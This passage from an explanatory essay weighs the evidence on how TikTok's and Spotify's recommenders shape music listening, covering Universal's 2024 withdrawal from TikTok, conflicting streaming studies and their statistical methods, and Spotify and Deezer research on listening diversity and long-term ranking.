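Kaplan and colleagues used the phone app to study how well people can steer the feed. Each of their automated accounts searched for one topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for the accounts that favoured them, and fitness 38 per cent. For accounts that skipped every video, the shares were 8.5 per cent for cooking and 1.5 per cent for each of the others. TikTok responded quickly, but more than half of the videos it showed the accounts that favoured a topic were still about other subjects.

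The team then copied the viewing history of a cooking account to several new accounts, so that only their later behaviour differed. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 per cent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". In 15 further runs across the three topics, some accounts went back to watching the topic they had rejected. The topic returned to the feed in 11 of the runs if the account had only skipped the videos, and in 5 if it had used "Not Interested".

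Someone who is sick of a song may have less control than this suggests. "Not Interested" applies to a video, and Kaplan and colleagues tested its effect on video topics rather than songs. A viewer who uses it on the fish stew video because they dislike the accordion music might just see fewer recipes.

### The American recommender after the sale

The donated histories and Mosnar and colleagues' audit predate TikTok's change of ownership in the United States. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American operations or face a ban, and in January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the app there.

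The clearest official description of what happened to the recommender is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers on whether federal employees could use TikTok on their work phones. The lawyers write that the venture is "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommender on American users' data. Their source is a letter from the venture's general counsel, who had an obvious interest in showing that the app had changed.

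Investors in TikTok's competitors dispute that the separation is real. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that ByteDance and the American company still have a deep operational relationship, and ask the court to let a former TikTok employee with inside information join the case. The investors have an interest in the outcome. According to Hiru News (July 2026), Reuters reported in September 2025, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance would keep the American business operations but hand over control of data, content and the algorithm.

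Even if the venture has completely retrained the recommender, the ranking targets may be the same as before. Retraining changes the predictions in the leaked formula, P and E, but the weights, V, are set separately, and the venture could leave them unchanged. New predictions could still affect music. A model trained only on Americans' behavior would have no data on how Brazilians responded to the Recife song, so it might take longer to show the song to anyone in Ohio. This is speculation, and testing it would require comparing the songs in American feeds before and after the retraining.

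### Fewer hits that last longer

Charts offer more direct evidence about music. *What Makes a Hit?*, a UC Davis news release, describes a study in which the communication researcher Cuihua Shen and colleagues in China and Hong Kong compared the Top 100 charts of TikTok and Spotify over two years between 2020 and 2022. TikTok's chart featured 321 songs and Spotify's 1,707. Only 68 songs appeared on both, which is 21 per cent of TikTok's hits and 4 per cent of Spotify's.

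By these figures, TikTok's chart was neither more varied nor quicker to change than Spotify's, despite TikTok's reputation for fast-moving trends and for giving unknown songs a chance. Most songs entered and left Spotify's chart faster than TikTok's. If both charts always had 100 places, a song spent an average of about seven and a half months on TikTok's chart and six weeks on Spotify's.

Sound reuse may be part of the reason, because each new video made with an old song puts it in front of viewers again. Albums probably make Spotify's chart change faster, since a dozen tracks from a star's new album can enter together and disappear within days. The way the charts are calculated could also matter. If TikTok counted uses over a longer period than Spotify counted plays, its chart would change more slowly even if people's listening did not.

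The charts also contained different kinds of music. Dance music and independent artists were prominent on TikTok, where users take up songs for dance challenges. Spotify's hits included more pop, hip-hop, songs about relationships and major-label releases. TikTok's chart might therefore be more diverse by label, even though it had far fewer songs. The release does not give each label's share of hits, which is needed to calculate an effective number of labels.

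A Top 100 also cannot show how concentrated listening is. Two apps could have identical charts even if those hundred songs accounted for 80 per cent of plays on one and 5 per cent on the other. The chart would also look the same whether every user heard the top song once a day among fifty others, or a small group heard it constantly and everyone else never heard it. The diversity of what each user hears would be very different in these two cases, and researchers could distinguish them only with data from individual feeds in which the songs are identified.

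A popular song can miss a chart that counts each uploaded sound separately. If the Recife song were uploaded under ten user names, each copy could fall just short of hundredth place, even though their combined total would put the song well inside the top hundred.

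## Does TikTok exposure raise or lower streaming elsewhere?

Only 68 songs reached both TikTok's and Spotify's Top 100 in the two years of charts that Shen and colleagues compared. TikTok describes a much closer link between the app and the charts. In November 2026 it published a report it had commissioned from Luminate, whose listening data Billboard uses for its charts. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok releases its 2026 Music Impact Report*, the report found that 94 per cent of the songs that reached the Billboard Global 200 in 2025 had already gone viral on TikTok.

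Exposure on TikTok could raise or lower streaming on other platforms. Someone who hears part of a song in a recipe video may look it up on Spotify and play the whole thing, which economists call complementarity, or promotion. Another viewer may hear the song in so many videos that they never want to stream it, an effect called substitution.

### Why the 94 per cent figure does not show cause

The 94 per cent figure is the share of chart songs that had gone viral. Judging whether going viral helps a song chart also requires the share of viral songs that reach the chart, which can vary widely while the first figure stays the same. Suppose 1,000 songs entered the chart and 940 of them had gone viral. One in ten viral songs charted if 9,400 songs went viral that year, but only one in a thousand did if 940,000 went viral.

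The definition of "viral" matters too. Music Week's *TikTok Music Impact Report reveals platform's key role in music consumption* explains that "viral" in the previous edition of the report meant a period of high engagement on TikTok. If the threshold is low, almost any song with a marketing budget will pass it. TikTok (2025) gave the share for 2024 as 84 per cent. A rise of ten points in a year could mean that TikTok became more important to hits, or just that more people were putting chart music in their videos.

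Popular songs also end up in TikTok videos even when TikTok didn't make them popular. When a star releases a single, the label buys advertising, radio stations play it, and fans start making videos on the first day. Billboard's charts are weekly, so the videos come before the song enters the chart, even if radio play and loyal fans alone put it there.

*How TikTok Fuels Fandom, Chart Success* (Houghton, 2026) also cites the report's findings that songs with a viral moment stayed on the chart four times as long as songs without one and had a median peak of 79th place, compared with 120th. But only about 6 per cent of chart entries had not gone viral first, and many of these may be album tracks, which tend to leave the chart quickly whether or not fans make videos with them.

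### Universal's withdrawal

A better test is to take music off TikTok and see what happens to it elsewhere. Universal Music Group, the largest record label, did this in 2024 during a licensing dispute. TikTok paid Universal for each video made with one of its songs, regardless of how many people watched it. Universal called the payments unfair and said they came to only about 1 per cent of its revenue. TikTok replied that it gave artists valuable promotion. They failed to agree on a new licence, and on 1 February TikTok muted existing videos with Universal's recordings and stopped users from making new ones. In early March the dispute spread to songs whose lyrics and melodies Universal controlled, including some recordings that belonged to other labels. The music came back after a new agreement on 1 May.

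Comparing Universal's streams before and after 1 February would not be enough, because streaming changes with the seasons and grows from year to year. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group:

effect = (Universal after − Universal before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose Universal's average song went from 1,000 to 1,010 streams a week, while the average song from Sony and Warner, the other two big labels, went from 1,000 to 1,040. Universal's average song gained 30 fewer weekly streams, so the estimated effect of the withdrawal is −30 streams a week, or −3 per cent of the starting level.

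This comparison works only if streams of the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the withdrawal. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. The withdrawal must also not affect streams of the comparison songs. If TikTok users replaced Universal's songs with Sony's, and this raised Sony's streams, the method would overstate Universal's loss.

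### Three studies with different answers

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *The Value of Silence*, analysed daily Spotify streams and YouTube views for 235,741 tracks from the three labels between October 2023 and April 2024. They found no overall effect on Universal's music. The estimate for Spotify was −0.3 per cent, which could easily be chance. But songs that had been available on TikTok before the dispute gained 2.3 per cent on Spotify and 2.2 per cent on YouTube, although the evidence for the YouTube gain was weak. Songs that had not been available on TikTok lost 1.4 per cent on Spotify and 2.6 per cent on YouTube.

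Songs that were never on TikTok lost streams when other songs left the app. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happened because viewers discover an artist through one song on TikTok and then look for the artist's other songs on a streaming service. Consistent with this, the losses came from artists who had some of their music on TikTok. The team found no significant change for artists with none, though this group was small. For the songs that gained streams, the team suggests that people who keep hearing a song's catchiest part on TikTok grow tired of it or feel no need to play it elsewhere.

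In *Social Media, Music Consumption, and Cross-Platform Spillover Effects*, Bairathi, Lambrecht and Rao reached the opposite conclusion about songs that people had used in TikTok videos. They followed such songs from 26 December 2023 to 5 March 2024 and weighted the Sony and Warner songs so that their earlier trend matched Universal's. Universal's songs lost 2.2 per cent of their Spotify streams, and people identified them 10.6 per cent less often with Shazam, an app that names a song playing nearby. Bairathi and colleagues interpret this as fewer people discovering the songs. Some of the fall may be mechanical, because viewers can use Shazam to identify the music in a TikTok video, but not when it is muted.

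The largest study of songs used on TikTok is *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* by Winkler, Hotz-Behofsits and colleagues (2026). To estimate how Universal's withdrawal of its music from TikTok affected streaming, they matched each of 53,753 Universal songs with a Sony or Warner song similar in age, Spotify streams over the previous nine weeks and number of TikTok videos made with it. Depending on the method of calculation, the withdrawal raised streams by 0.6 per cent or lowered them by about 3 per cent.

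### How the average can rise while the total falls

Both of Winkler and colleagues' answers can be right, because they answer different questions. Imagine nine songs with 1,000 streams each and a hit with 100,000. After the withdrawal, each of the nine gains 1 per cent and the hit loses 5 per cent. The average change per song is

(9 × 1 − 5) / 10 = +0.4 per cent

The small songs have gained 90 streams between them, but the hit has lost 5,000, so the total falls by 4.5 per cent, from 109,000 to 104,090. A researcher who measures the effect on the typical song therefore finds a small gain, despite the much larger loss in total streams.

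Real streams and creations are distributed almost as unevenly as in this example. In Winkler and colleagues' data, the most-streamed tenth of songs received 76 per cent of Spotify streams, and the tenth with the most creations accounted for 96 per cent of all creations. The researchers call this second group the viral head, and it partly overlaps with the most-streamed tenth. The table shows their estimates for the twelve weeks from 1 February, converted to percentages.

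| Method | All songs | Viral head | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms, every song counts equally | +0.6% | −1.3% | +0.9% |
| Logarithms, songs count in proportion to their earlier streams | −2.8% | −4.8% | +0.1% |
| Poisson regression, based on the number of streams | −3.1% | −5.3% | +0.4% |

The first method, which Cheng and colleagues used for their main results, roughly averages the songs' percentage changes. The second changes only the weights, and that alone turns a gain into a loss. The third estimates the percentage change in the mean number of streams, so hits affect it much more than obscure songs do. In the last two rows, the small gains outside the viral head could be due to chance.

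The logarithms cause another problem, because their average also depends on how much a song's streams fluctuate. A song that alternates between 500 and 1,500 streams a week has a mean of 1,000, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 866. If the song settles at a steady 1,000, the logarithmic average rises by 15 per cent, though total streams have not changed. Universal's songs did fluctuate less after they left TikTok, possibly because they had fewer viral spikes. Winkler and colleagues think this helps explain the gains among less viral songs. But their simulation of the problem produced a false gain of only 0.08 per cent, about a tenth of the 0.9 per cent gain in the real data, so some of that gain may be real substitution.

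### Cheng and colleagues' reply

Bairathi and colleagues argued that using logarithms could reverse the sign of the effect. In response, Cheng and colleagues tested whether their data met the mathematical condition for such a reversal and found that it did not. They also repeated the analysis with raw stream counts, and the effect was still zero or positive overall and positive for songs that had been on TikTok. They add that TikTok agreed to pay Universal more in May 2024, which they think would have been unlikely if the app had been promoting the label's music overall.

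The analysis of plain stream counts is not very reassuring. It implies that leaving TikTok raised the average Universal song's Spotify streams by 506 per cent, which Cheng and colleagues call unreasonably large and attribute to the skewed data. The data also seem to contain errors, since the highest value is 231 billion streams of one track in one day, or about 28 for every person alive. When the team removed the top 1 per cent of observations, the estimated gain shrank to 312 streams a day. But this also removed the biggest hits, where Winkler and colleagues found most of the losses.

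The errors have less effect on the main results, because logarithms reduce the influence of extreme values, but they greatly affect the estimate that Universal would gain about $317 million a year on Spotify by staying off TikTok. That estimate is based on 5.1 trillion Spotify streams a year for 35,837 Universal songs, which is more than the paper's figure of 4.1 trillion for everything Americans streamed in 2023. In earlier slides on *The Value of Silence*, Yoganarasimhan estimated the gain at about $900 million.

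The new licence is also weak evidence against a promotional effect, because TikTok could have had good reason to pay more even if it was helping Universal's songs a little. TikTok needs music to keep people watching, and Cheng and colleagues mention an experiment in Australia and New Zealand in which users spent less time on the app when TikTok restricted their access to popular songs. The promotion may also have been worth less than the licence. Winkler and colleagues estimate that Universal lost 2.7 billion streams in the first twelve weeks, which would be worth about $9 million at 0.35 cents each. Universal had been earning around $111 million a year from TikTok, or about $26 million in twelve weeks.

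The reply also doesn't settle how to weight songs. Winkler and colleagues found a loss while still using logarithms, by giving more weight to songs with more streams.

The arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues report that more popular tracks tended to benefit from the withdrawal, while Winkler and colleagues found losses among the songs most used on TikTok, even when every song counted equally. Popularity on Spotify is not the same as use on TikTok, but the two are related closely enough that these findings conflict. The conflict probably comes from differences in the data. Winkler and colleagues left out songs with fewer than 1,000 streams a week and artists who released an album during the period, and they matched songs one by one. Cheng and colleagues kept far more obscure songs. In their data, Universal's songs did not always follow the same trend as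 the others before the dispute, although the difference was very small.

The case that the withdrawal reduced total streams seems stronger, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Winkler and colleagues estimate a fall of 1.1 per cent without matching, and 1.8 per cent if each comparison song can be used only once. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a 2024 version of Winkler and colleagues' study, with fewer weeks of data and a different method, found that the withdrawal had increased streams.

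Switching between labels explains only a little of the loss. Winkler and colleagues examined the posts of 15,454 TikTok users and found that people who had relied on Universal's music mostly made fewer videos with music. Only about 16 per cent of the missing Universal posts were replaced by posts with Sony or Warner songs. Under the team's cautious assumptions, the estimate overstates Universal's own loss by at most 16 per cent, which would lower it from 3.1 per cent to about 2.6.

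### Losses that outlasted the dispute

The effect took time to appear. Winkler and colleagues estimate that Universal's songs lost 0.4 per cent of their streams in the first five weeks off TikTok, which could be chance, then 4.7 per cent in the next seven weeks, and 8.1 per cent in the five weeks around and after their return. Among the most viral songs, the loss in that final period was 11.8 per cent. This timing fits poorly with Bairathi and colleagues' study, which found a 2.2 per cent loss in data that ended on 5 March.

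Spotify's playlists may explain why songs kept losing listeners after they returned to TikTok, since these playlists tend to pick up songs that are already gaining momentum. For each song, Winkler and colleagues added up the followers of all the Spotify-curated playlists that included it. For the viral head, this potential audience shrank gradually after the withdrawal, more noticeably from March, and did not recover when the music returned to TikTok. A song that lost its chance to go viral in February may also have lost a place on a large playlist in March, and the plays that playlist would have brought in May.

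Another possible explanation for a gap that widens after its supposed cause has gone is that the two groups of songs were diverging for some other reason. The team tested this with 25,093 Universal songs that nobody had used on TikTok before the dispute. These songs showed no significant change at any stage, which makes a label-wide cause, such as a cut in Universal's marketing, less likely but doesn't rule out a cause that affected only viral songs. The result is also in tension with the losses that Cheng and colleagues found for songs that had not been on TikTok.

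Universal also had about 9 per cent fewer songs than expected across Spotify's Top 200 charts in 69 countries, or roughly five fewer per country each week. This figure exaggerates the loss because a chart has a fixed number of places. When a song from another label replaces a Universal song, the comparison counts both Universal's loss and the other label's gain.

### The 2025 outage

A second interruption affected every label. TikTok shut down in the United States for about 14 hours on 19 January 2025, the deadline US law had set for its sale. Apple and Google kept the app out of their app stores until 13 February, so people who had deleted it could not reinstall it. In the first week, TikTok's traffic averaged about 30 per cent below its earlier level.

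Winkler and colleagues compared daily streams of 42,850 popular songs in the United States with streams in nine other countries, including Brazil, Canada and Germany. American streams were about 5.1 per cent lower than expected over the first seven days and 2.8 per cent lower over fourteen. If people had simply spent their usual TikTok time on Spotify, streams should have risen.

The outage avoids the problem of users switching from one label to another, but its timing is a weakness. The largest fall, about 11 per cent, came on 20 January, two days after the reference date. That Monday was both a public holiday in the United States and the day of the presidential inauguration, so many Americans probably listened to less music than usual, regardless of TikTok. This can't easily explain all of a lower average over two weeks, but it may explain part of it.

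### From hearing a song to playing it

If TikTok promotes music, its effect per viewer must be very small. MIDiA Research (2025), an entertainment research firm, surveyed 10,000 people in several countries. Almost half said that hearing music on social media had not led them to stream any of it in the previous month. A common reason, especially among people aged 16 to 24, was that they already heard the song enough on social media. More than half said that when they hear music on social media, they have often heard it somewhere else first.

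The survey also found that people who had discovered an artist and followed them on TikTok were less likely to listen to more of the artist's music (26 per cent) than people who had done so on other social platforms (45 per cent). People who preferred to discover music on streaming services were more likely to play more by an artist they had found (74 per cent) than people who preferred TikTok (48 per cent). These figures are self-reported, and people who prefer to discover music on streaming services may already be keener listeners.

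None of this rules out a gain in streams. Cheng and colleagues cite almost 5 billion views for the 1,000 most popular TikTok videos with Kate Bush's "Running Up That Hill". If one view in a thousand led to a single play on Spotify, that would add almost 5 million plays. Total streams would rise only if these extra plays outnumbered the ones lost because people had heard enough of the song, which a survey of this kind cannot measure.

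TikTok users also appear to save far more songs to streaming services than they did around the time of the dispute. TikTok's Add to Music App feature lets viewers save a song to Spotify or a similar service without leaving TikTok. Net Influencer's *TikTok’s Add to Music App Surpasses 6 Billion Track Saves* reports that, by TikTok's count, users made over 6 billion saves in the twelve months to April 2026. In February 2025, TikTok had put the total since the feature began at over a billion. A label that withdrew its music today might therefore lose more than it would have in 2024, although users may not play the songs they save, and MIDiA Research found that fewer than a third of TikTok users had ever tried the feature.

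### What this means for concentration

If Winkler and colleagues are right, TikTok makes listening on Spotify slightly more concentrated, because it adds plays to songs that already have many and does little for the rest. Before the withdrawal, the viral head (the songs used most on TikTok) received about 60 per cent of the streams of the Universal songs in the study. Removing 5.3 per cent of the viral head's streams and leaving the other songs unchanged lowers that share to about 58.4 per cent. On these figures, TikTok was adding little more than one percentage point to the share.

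Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. If popular songs gain streams and obscure ones lose them when music leaves TikTok, then the app had been spreading listening slightly more evenly. The dispute over whether TikTok promotes or replaces streaming is therefore also about whether it concentrates listening.

Music use on TikTok itself is very concentrated. In Winkler and colleagues' matched sample, half of the songs had 180 creations or fewer, while the most-used Universal song had more than 14 million. Views are probably even more unequal, because among the small set of songs with view counts, those with more creations also had more views per creation. The sample also leaves out songs with no creations, and including them would raise the top tenth's share above 96 per cent.

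These figures do not show how songs got into the viral head. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some songs may have become popular on Spotify only after people discovered them on TikTok, and that their analysis does not capture this. The other studies of the withdrawal do not capture it either, because they start from songs that already had an audience. If TikTok regularly lifts unknown musicians to the top, listening could be just as concentrated but on different people. The songs in all three studies also belonged to Universal, Sony or Warner. If the Recife band released its song independently, the studies offer only indirect evidence of what it would lose by leaving TikTok after a hit, and no evidence of whether it would have had the hit without TikTok.

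## Spotify: personalised playlists and familiar music

Critics often say that Spotify keeps listeners in their "comfort zone", though Spotify has not published such a target. The phrase does fit a recognisable kind of personalised playlist, made mostly of tracks the listener knows or very similar ones, which can be called a comfort-zone playlist.

If the listener in Lisbon hears the Recife song on TikTok and saves it to Spotify, it may soon turn up in playlists like this. Someone with the same tastes who doesn't use TikTok may never hear it, because Spotify's recommender would have to rank it above songs this person already loves.

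### Why predicted plays favour familiar music

In their papers, Spotify's researchers often count a music recommendation as a success if the listener plays the track instead of skipping it. This gives familiar songs an advantage even if the listener would enjoy new ones just as much, because the model has more data on the familiar ones.

Suppose a model predicts from forty past plays that a listener will finish a favourite fado song 80 per cent of the time (the numbers are invented). It can also recommend two new songs. The listener would finish one 95 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent, but the model has no data to distinguish them, so its best prediction for each is 55 per cent. It therefore ranks the fado song above both, including the new song the listener would have liked more.

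Skipping data from Spotify is consistent with this. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (Hansen, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes work with Spotify's researchers, reports an analysis of 2 million recommended tracks. Listeners skipped a track less often if its vector was close to the average vector of the songs they had played before, but a track's popularity had no correlation with skipping. If the aim is to avoid skips, there is therefore a reason to recommend music close to each person's taste, but no obvious reason to stick to hits. The Recife song could do well among people who already like accordion music.

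A completed play is a weak sign of enjoyment. Hansen points out that people often listen passively, and that a track plays to the end unless they act to skip it. In research cited by Moscati and colleagues, people liked music more as it became familiar, up to a peak, and then liked it less.

Spotify also has a financial reason to look beyond the next play. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten songs a month as for a thousand, so how long they stay matters most. If 2 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 1/0.02, or 50 months. If 1.5 per cent cancel, it lasts about 67 months. Recommending new music could therefore make sense even if a listener skips many of the songs, as long as they find a favourite band that keeps them subscribed.

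It is hard to measure how a single recommendation affects whether someone stays with Spotify, because it is a tiny part of their experience and people cancel for many unrelated reasons. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare the problem to working out how one unhealthy meal affects a person's health over a lifetime. Engineers therefore tend to train recommenders on quick signals such as plays and skips, even when the company cares about retention.

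### The Discover Weekly bug

Spotify delivers Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist of 30 songs, every Monday. A popular story about the playlist seems to show that listeners want familiar music even when they ask for discoveries. Matt Ogle, who helped build Discover Weekly, told the story to the journalist Derek Thompson. Lakeside Collaborative's *How Marketers Get Us Everytime* reprints the passage from Thompson's article.

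The playlist was supposed to contain only songs that the user had never played. In the first internal test, a bug let some known songs through. When Ogle's team fixed the bug, engagement fell. Ogle concluded that a little familiarity made people trust the playlist, especially if they were using it for the first time.

Anecdote, a business storytelling company, retells the story more dramatically: Spotify released the playlist to "lots of listeners", engagement "plummeted", and the team put the bug back. Thompson's article describes an internal test and a fall in engagement, and gives no figures.

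Even the original version is weak evidence. Spotify's staff may not listen like the public, and the account describes a before-and-after comparison rather than a comparison of two randomly assigned groups. Engagement with a new feature often drops once people have tried it, so it could have dropped here even if the team had not fixed the bug.

Even if Ogle was right about the cause, we can conclude only that a little familiarity made the playlist more appealing. Thompson writes that even one familiar band or song was enough. A playlist with two known songs and 28 new ones is still 93 per cent new, and the familiar songs may even have led people to try more of the new ones.

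### Seventy billion plays

Much of the debate about Spotify and diversity goes back to a study by Anderson and colleagues, who used the company's own data. They analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in the first 28 days of July 2019, or roughly 25 plays per person per day. They left out users of the free version, which limits skipping and choice.

The team classed each play as organic or programmed. Organic plays came from searches, the listener's own collection and playlists made by other users. Programmed plays came from personalised playlists, radio stations generated from a song, charts, and playlists curated by Spotify. The team then gave each subscriber a separate generalist-specialist score for each class. For the great majority, programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening.

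The pattern varied with age but hardly differed between men and women. Compared with people aged 18 to 24, those over 45 had less diverse organic listening and more diverse programmed listening. Recommendations may therefore do more to broaden what older people hear, or older people may use them differently.

Subscribers' overall diversity was fairly stable. The correlation between their scores was 0.72 for consecutive months and 0.56 for months a year apart. Subscribers who became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 played relatively more from their own playlists, and less from radio, curated playlists and charts, than those who became less diverse.

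Diverse listeners were also more likely to stay with Spotify and to start paying for it. The table compares people with similar levels of activity. The figures are percentage points above or below the average for all users.

| Outcome a year later | Specialists | Generalists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers who had left | +30 | +5 | 25 |
| Highly active subscribers who had left | +3 | −7 | 10 |
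| Most active free users who had subscribed | +3 | +38 | 35 |

If Spotify's recommender narrows what people listen to, and narrow listening makes them leave, the company is harming its own business by optimising for plays. Anderson and colleagues raise this possibility but do not claim to have shown it.

One randomised experiment covered 540,000 users of Spotify's free version over one week. It used seven playlists, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each user, a ranking method selected 70 to 100 songs from each playlist's pool of more than 400. One method picked the most popular songs, and another picked the songs closest to the user's past listening.

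Ranking by closeness to past listening, which the team called relevance, increased plays by 25.66 per cent among specialists and 10.03 per cent among generalists. It also increased skips, by 2.89 per cent among specialists and 4.71 per cent among generalists. A third method, a neural network trained to predict whether people would finish each song, added another 1 or 2 per cent to plays and reduced specialists' skips by almost 10 per cent.

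The experiment is good evidence that playlists close to people's taste get more plays in the short term, particularly from people whose taste is already narrow. It did not test whether a week of such playlists narrowed anyone's taste or made anyone leave Spotify.

### Does the recommender cause the difference?

The gap between organic and programmed listening could exist even if recommendations had no effect on taste. People may turn to a personalised playlist when they want more of the same, such as an hour of techno for a run, and search for songs themselves when they feel curious. Anderson and colleagues mention this explanation.

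The two classes also don't show how a listener first found a song. If someone discovers the Recife song through Discover Weekly and adds it to their own playlist, every later play from that playlist counts as organic. Much of a person's varied organic listening could therefore have started with a recommender. Shakespeare and Roth (2021), in *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms*, followed Deezer users for two years to examine how people take up recommendations.

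Part of the gap may come from how the generalist-specialist score is calculated. If someone plays n completely unrelated songs equally often, their score is 1/√n, so one song gives 1, two give 0.71, and four give 0.5. A person who played only a handful of programmed songs would therefore look like a specialist in their programmed listening, however varied the songs were. The comparison of organic and programmed scores did not correct for this. The effect should be small for people who listened to a lot of both, but it could matter for subscribers who rarely played anything programmed.

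The link between diversity and retention has other possible explanations. People who love music may both explore more and keep their subscriptions. Shared family accounts could produce the same pattern, because a mix of nursery rhymes, metal and jazz looks very diverse and several people would object to cancelling. In either case, recommending fado to a contented techno fan would not make that person stay longer.

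Changes over time are somewhat better evidence, because they compare people with their own past behaviour. But the recommender may not be the cause of those changes. For example, someone who moves in with a jazz lover may start playing new kinds of music from their own playlists, which would make their listening both more diverse and more organic.

Holtz and colleagues found no lasting effect on podcast listening after the podcast experiment ended, including on what people sought out for themselves. This is weak evidence that recommendations don't change habits so easily, because the experiment was short and Spotify briefly removed the row of podcasts afterwards, which itself affected how many podcasts people streamed.

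Another problem with blaming an algorithm for the difference is that human editors choose the songs for many of the playlists that Anderson and colleagues counted as programmed. An editor makes a classic rock playlist narrow on purpose. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from personalised recommendations and how much from ordinary themed playlists.

### Editors and algorithms on Deezer

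Villermet and colleagues avoided this problem by using Deezer records that show whether the listener, an algorithm or an editor picked each song. They sorted subscribers into four groups by how each usually found music.

| Group | Share of subscribers | Plays picked by listener / algorithm / editors, typical member | Plays going to the 392 most popular artists | Different songs divided by plays |
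|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36% / 58% / 6% | 44% | 0.39 |
| Editorial | 8% | 55% / 7% / 38% | 59% | 0.41 |
| Organic | 19% | 70% / 23% / 7% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Very organic | 62% | 94% / 2% / 4% | 52% | 0.28 |

(The last column is an average of figures calculated separately for each hour of the day.)

Algorithms picked 9 per cent of the plays of the 73 most popular artists, but between 15 and 18 per cent of the plays of less popular ones. The pattern was reversed for editors, who picked 8 per cent of the plays of the 392 most popular artists and 5 per cent of the plays of everyone else. A study that combines both in one "programmed" class averages out this difference.

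The effect on listeners depended on what they chose for themselves. Very organic listeners tended to pick big stars, and the algorithm's selections for them leaned towards lesser-known artists. Members of the organic group already preferred lesser-known artists, and editors' playlists shifted their listening towards big stars. Villermet and colleagues suggest the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles".

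Very organic listeners, who relied least on recommendations, also repeated songs the most, even compared with people who listened as much as they did.

This doesn't contradict Anderson and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Someone who plays the same twenty songs all year repeats a lot, but still counts as a generalist on the generalist-specialist score if each song is in a different style. If an algorithm instead plays them a thousand different obscure techno tracks, they count as a specialist, even though they never repeat a song or hear famous artists. Deezer's recommender may also differ from Spotify's.

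The study's subscribers chose how to listen, so the differences between groups may reflect the kind of people in them. Each group also tended to repeat songs most in the kind of listening it used most. Villermet and colleagues interpret this as people exploring through the kinds they use less, but the pattern is partly arithmetic, because the ratio of different songs to plays tends to fall as plays increase.

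Even rather repetitive streaming looks varied compared with pop radio. The most repetitive group on Deezer had a ratio of 0.28, and the pop station NRJ had 0.03. A station broadcasts many more songs in a year than one person hears, which lowers its ratio, but the eclectic public station FIP still had a ratio of 0.60.

### How the scale of measurement changes the answer

Such studies disagree partly because researchers work at different scales, looking at songs or genres, one session or a whole year, one person or an entire country. Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) put scale at the centre of the debate in *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*.

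For example, suppose a listener chooses 100 plays and an algorithm picks another 100. The listener plays 20 favourites five times each, with five songs from each of four genres. The algorithm picks 100 different techno tracks by 50 artists.

| Effective number | Chosen by the listener | Picked by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 20 | 100 |
| Genres | 4 | 1 |

The algorithm's picks are five times as diverse when measured by song, but only a quarter as diverse when measured by genre. Anderson and colleagues' score is closer to the genre measure and Villermet and colleagues' ratio is closer to the song measure, so both findings could be true of the same person.

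Measured diversity also depends on the length of time studied. If a service offers a samba mix on Monday, a techno mix on Tuesday and a different genre on each of the other five days, the effective number of genres is 1 for each day but 7 for the week. The same recommender could therefore appear to limit people to one genre in an experiment that measures single sessions, but to offer them a wide range in a study of the whole week.

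Listening in places with large populations could be more varied because individuals explore more or simply because there are more kinds of people. Lee, Hennequin and Moussallam ask which is the case in *Understanding Individual and Collective Diversity of Cultural Consumption*.

Averages can also hide a widening gap between groups, because a service can broaden listening overall while doing much more for people who already had broad tastes. Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, found evidence against the idea that streaming platforms trap people in filter bubbles, but also found that platforms widened social differences in how varied people's cultural consumption was.

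### Rewarding what people return to

Spotify's researchers have tried to build the longer term into the ranking itself. The best-documented example is the system that Maystre and colleagues developed for podcasts, which Spotify now uses in several parts of the app. For podcasts that the user has never played, it calculates

score = P(listen) × (1 + R)

P(listen) is the chance that the user will play the podcast if Spotify recommends it. R is the number of days the model predicts they will return to it over roughly the next two months. The 1 stands for the first day of listening.

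Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of trying a celebrity interview podcast and would then return on two days. They have a 6 per cent chance of trying a history podcast but would return on nine days. Counting the day of the first play, the interview podcast scores 0.10 × 3, or 0.30, and the history podcast scores 0.06 × 10, or 0.60. A recommender that ranked podcasts only by the chance of a first play would choose the interview podcast.

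Maystre and colleagues tested the long-term formula in twelve countries by showing each user one podcast on a banner. For 63 per cent of users, the ranking methods they compared did not all pick the same podcast. Among these users, the long-term formula led to 81 per cent more listening to the recommended podcast over sixty days than a method that maximised first plays. Fewer people tried the podcast it recommended, but those who did listened much more.

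The 81 per cent figure applies to a single podcast per user. In a nine-week test of a whole row of recommendations, total podcast listening was 1.7 per cent higher in the eighth week. That is a more realistic measure of the benefit to Spotify, and still a sizeable gain from changing one row.

However, the formula does not reward variety. A true-crime fan, for example, is probably most likely to return to another true-crime podcast. Podcasts have new episodes to return for, but returning to music usually means replaying the same track. A version for songs might therefore introduce people to new favourites and then encourage them to replay them, which would increase novelty at first but not necessarily diversity.

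The researchers' proposal for podcasts that people already know may be more relevant to comfort-zone playlists. It credits a recommendation only with the difference it makes:

effect on listening = P(listen with recommendation) − P(listen without it)

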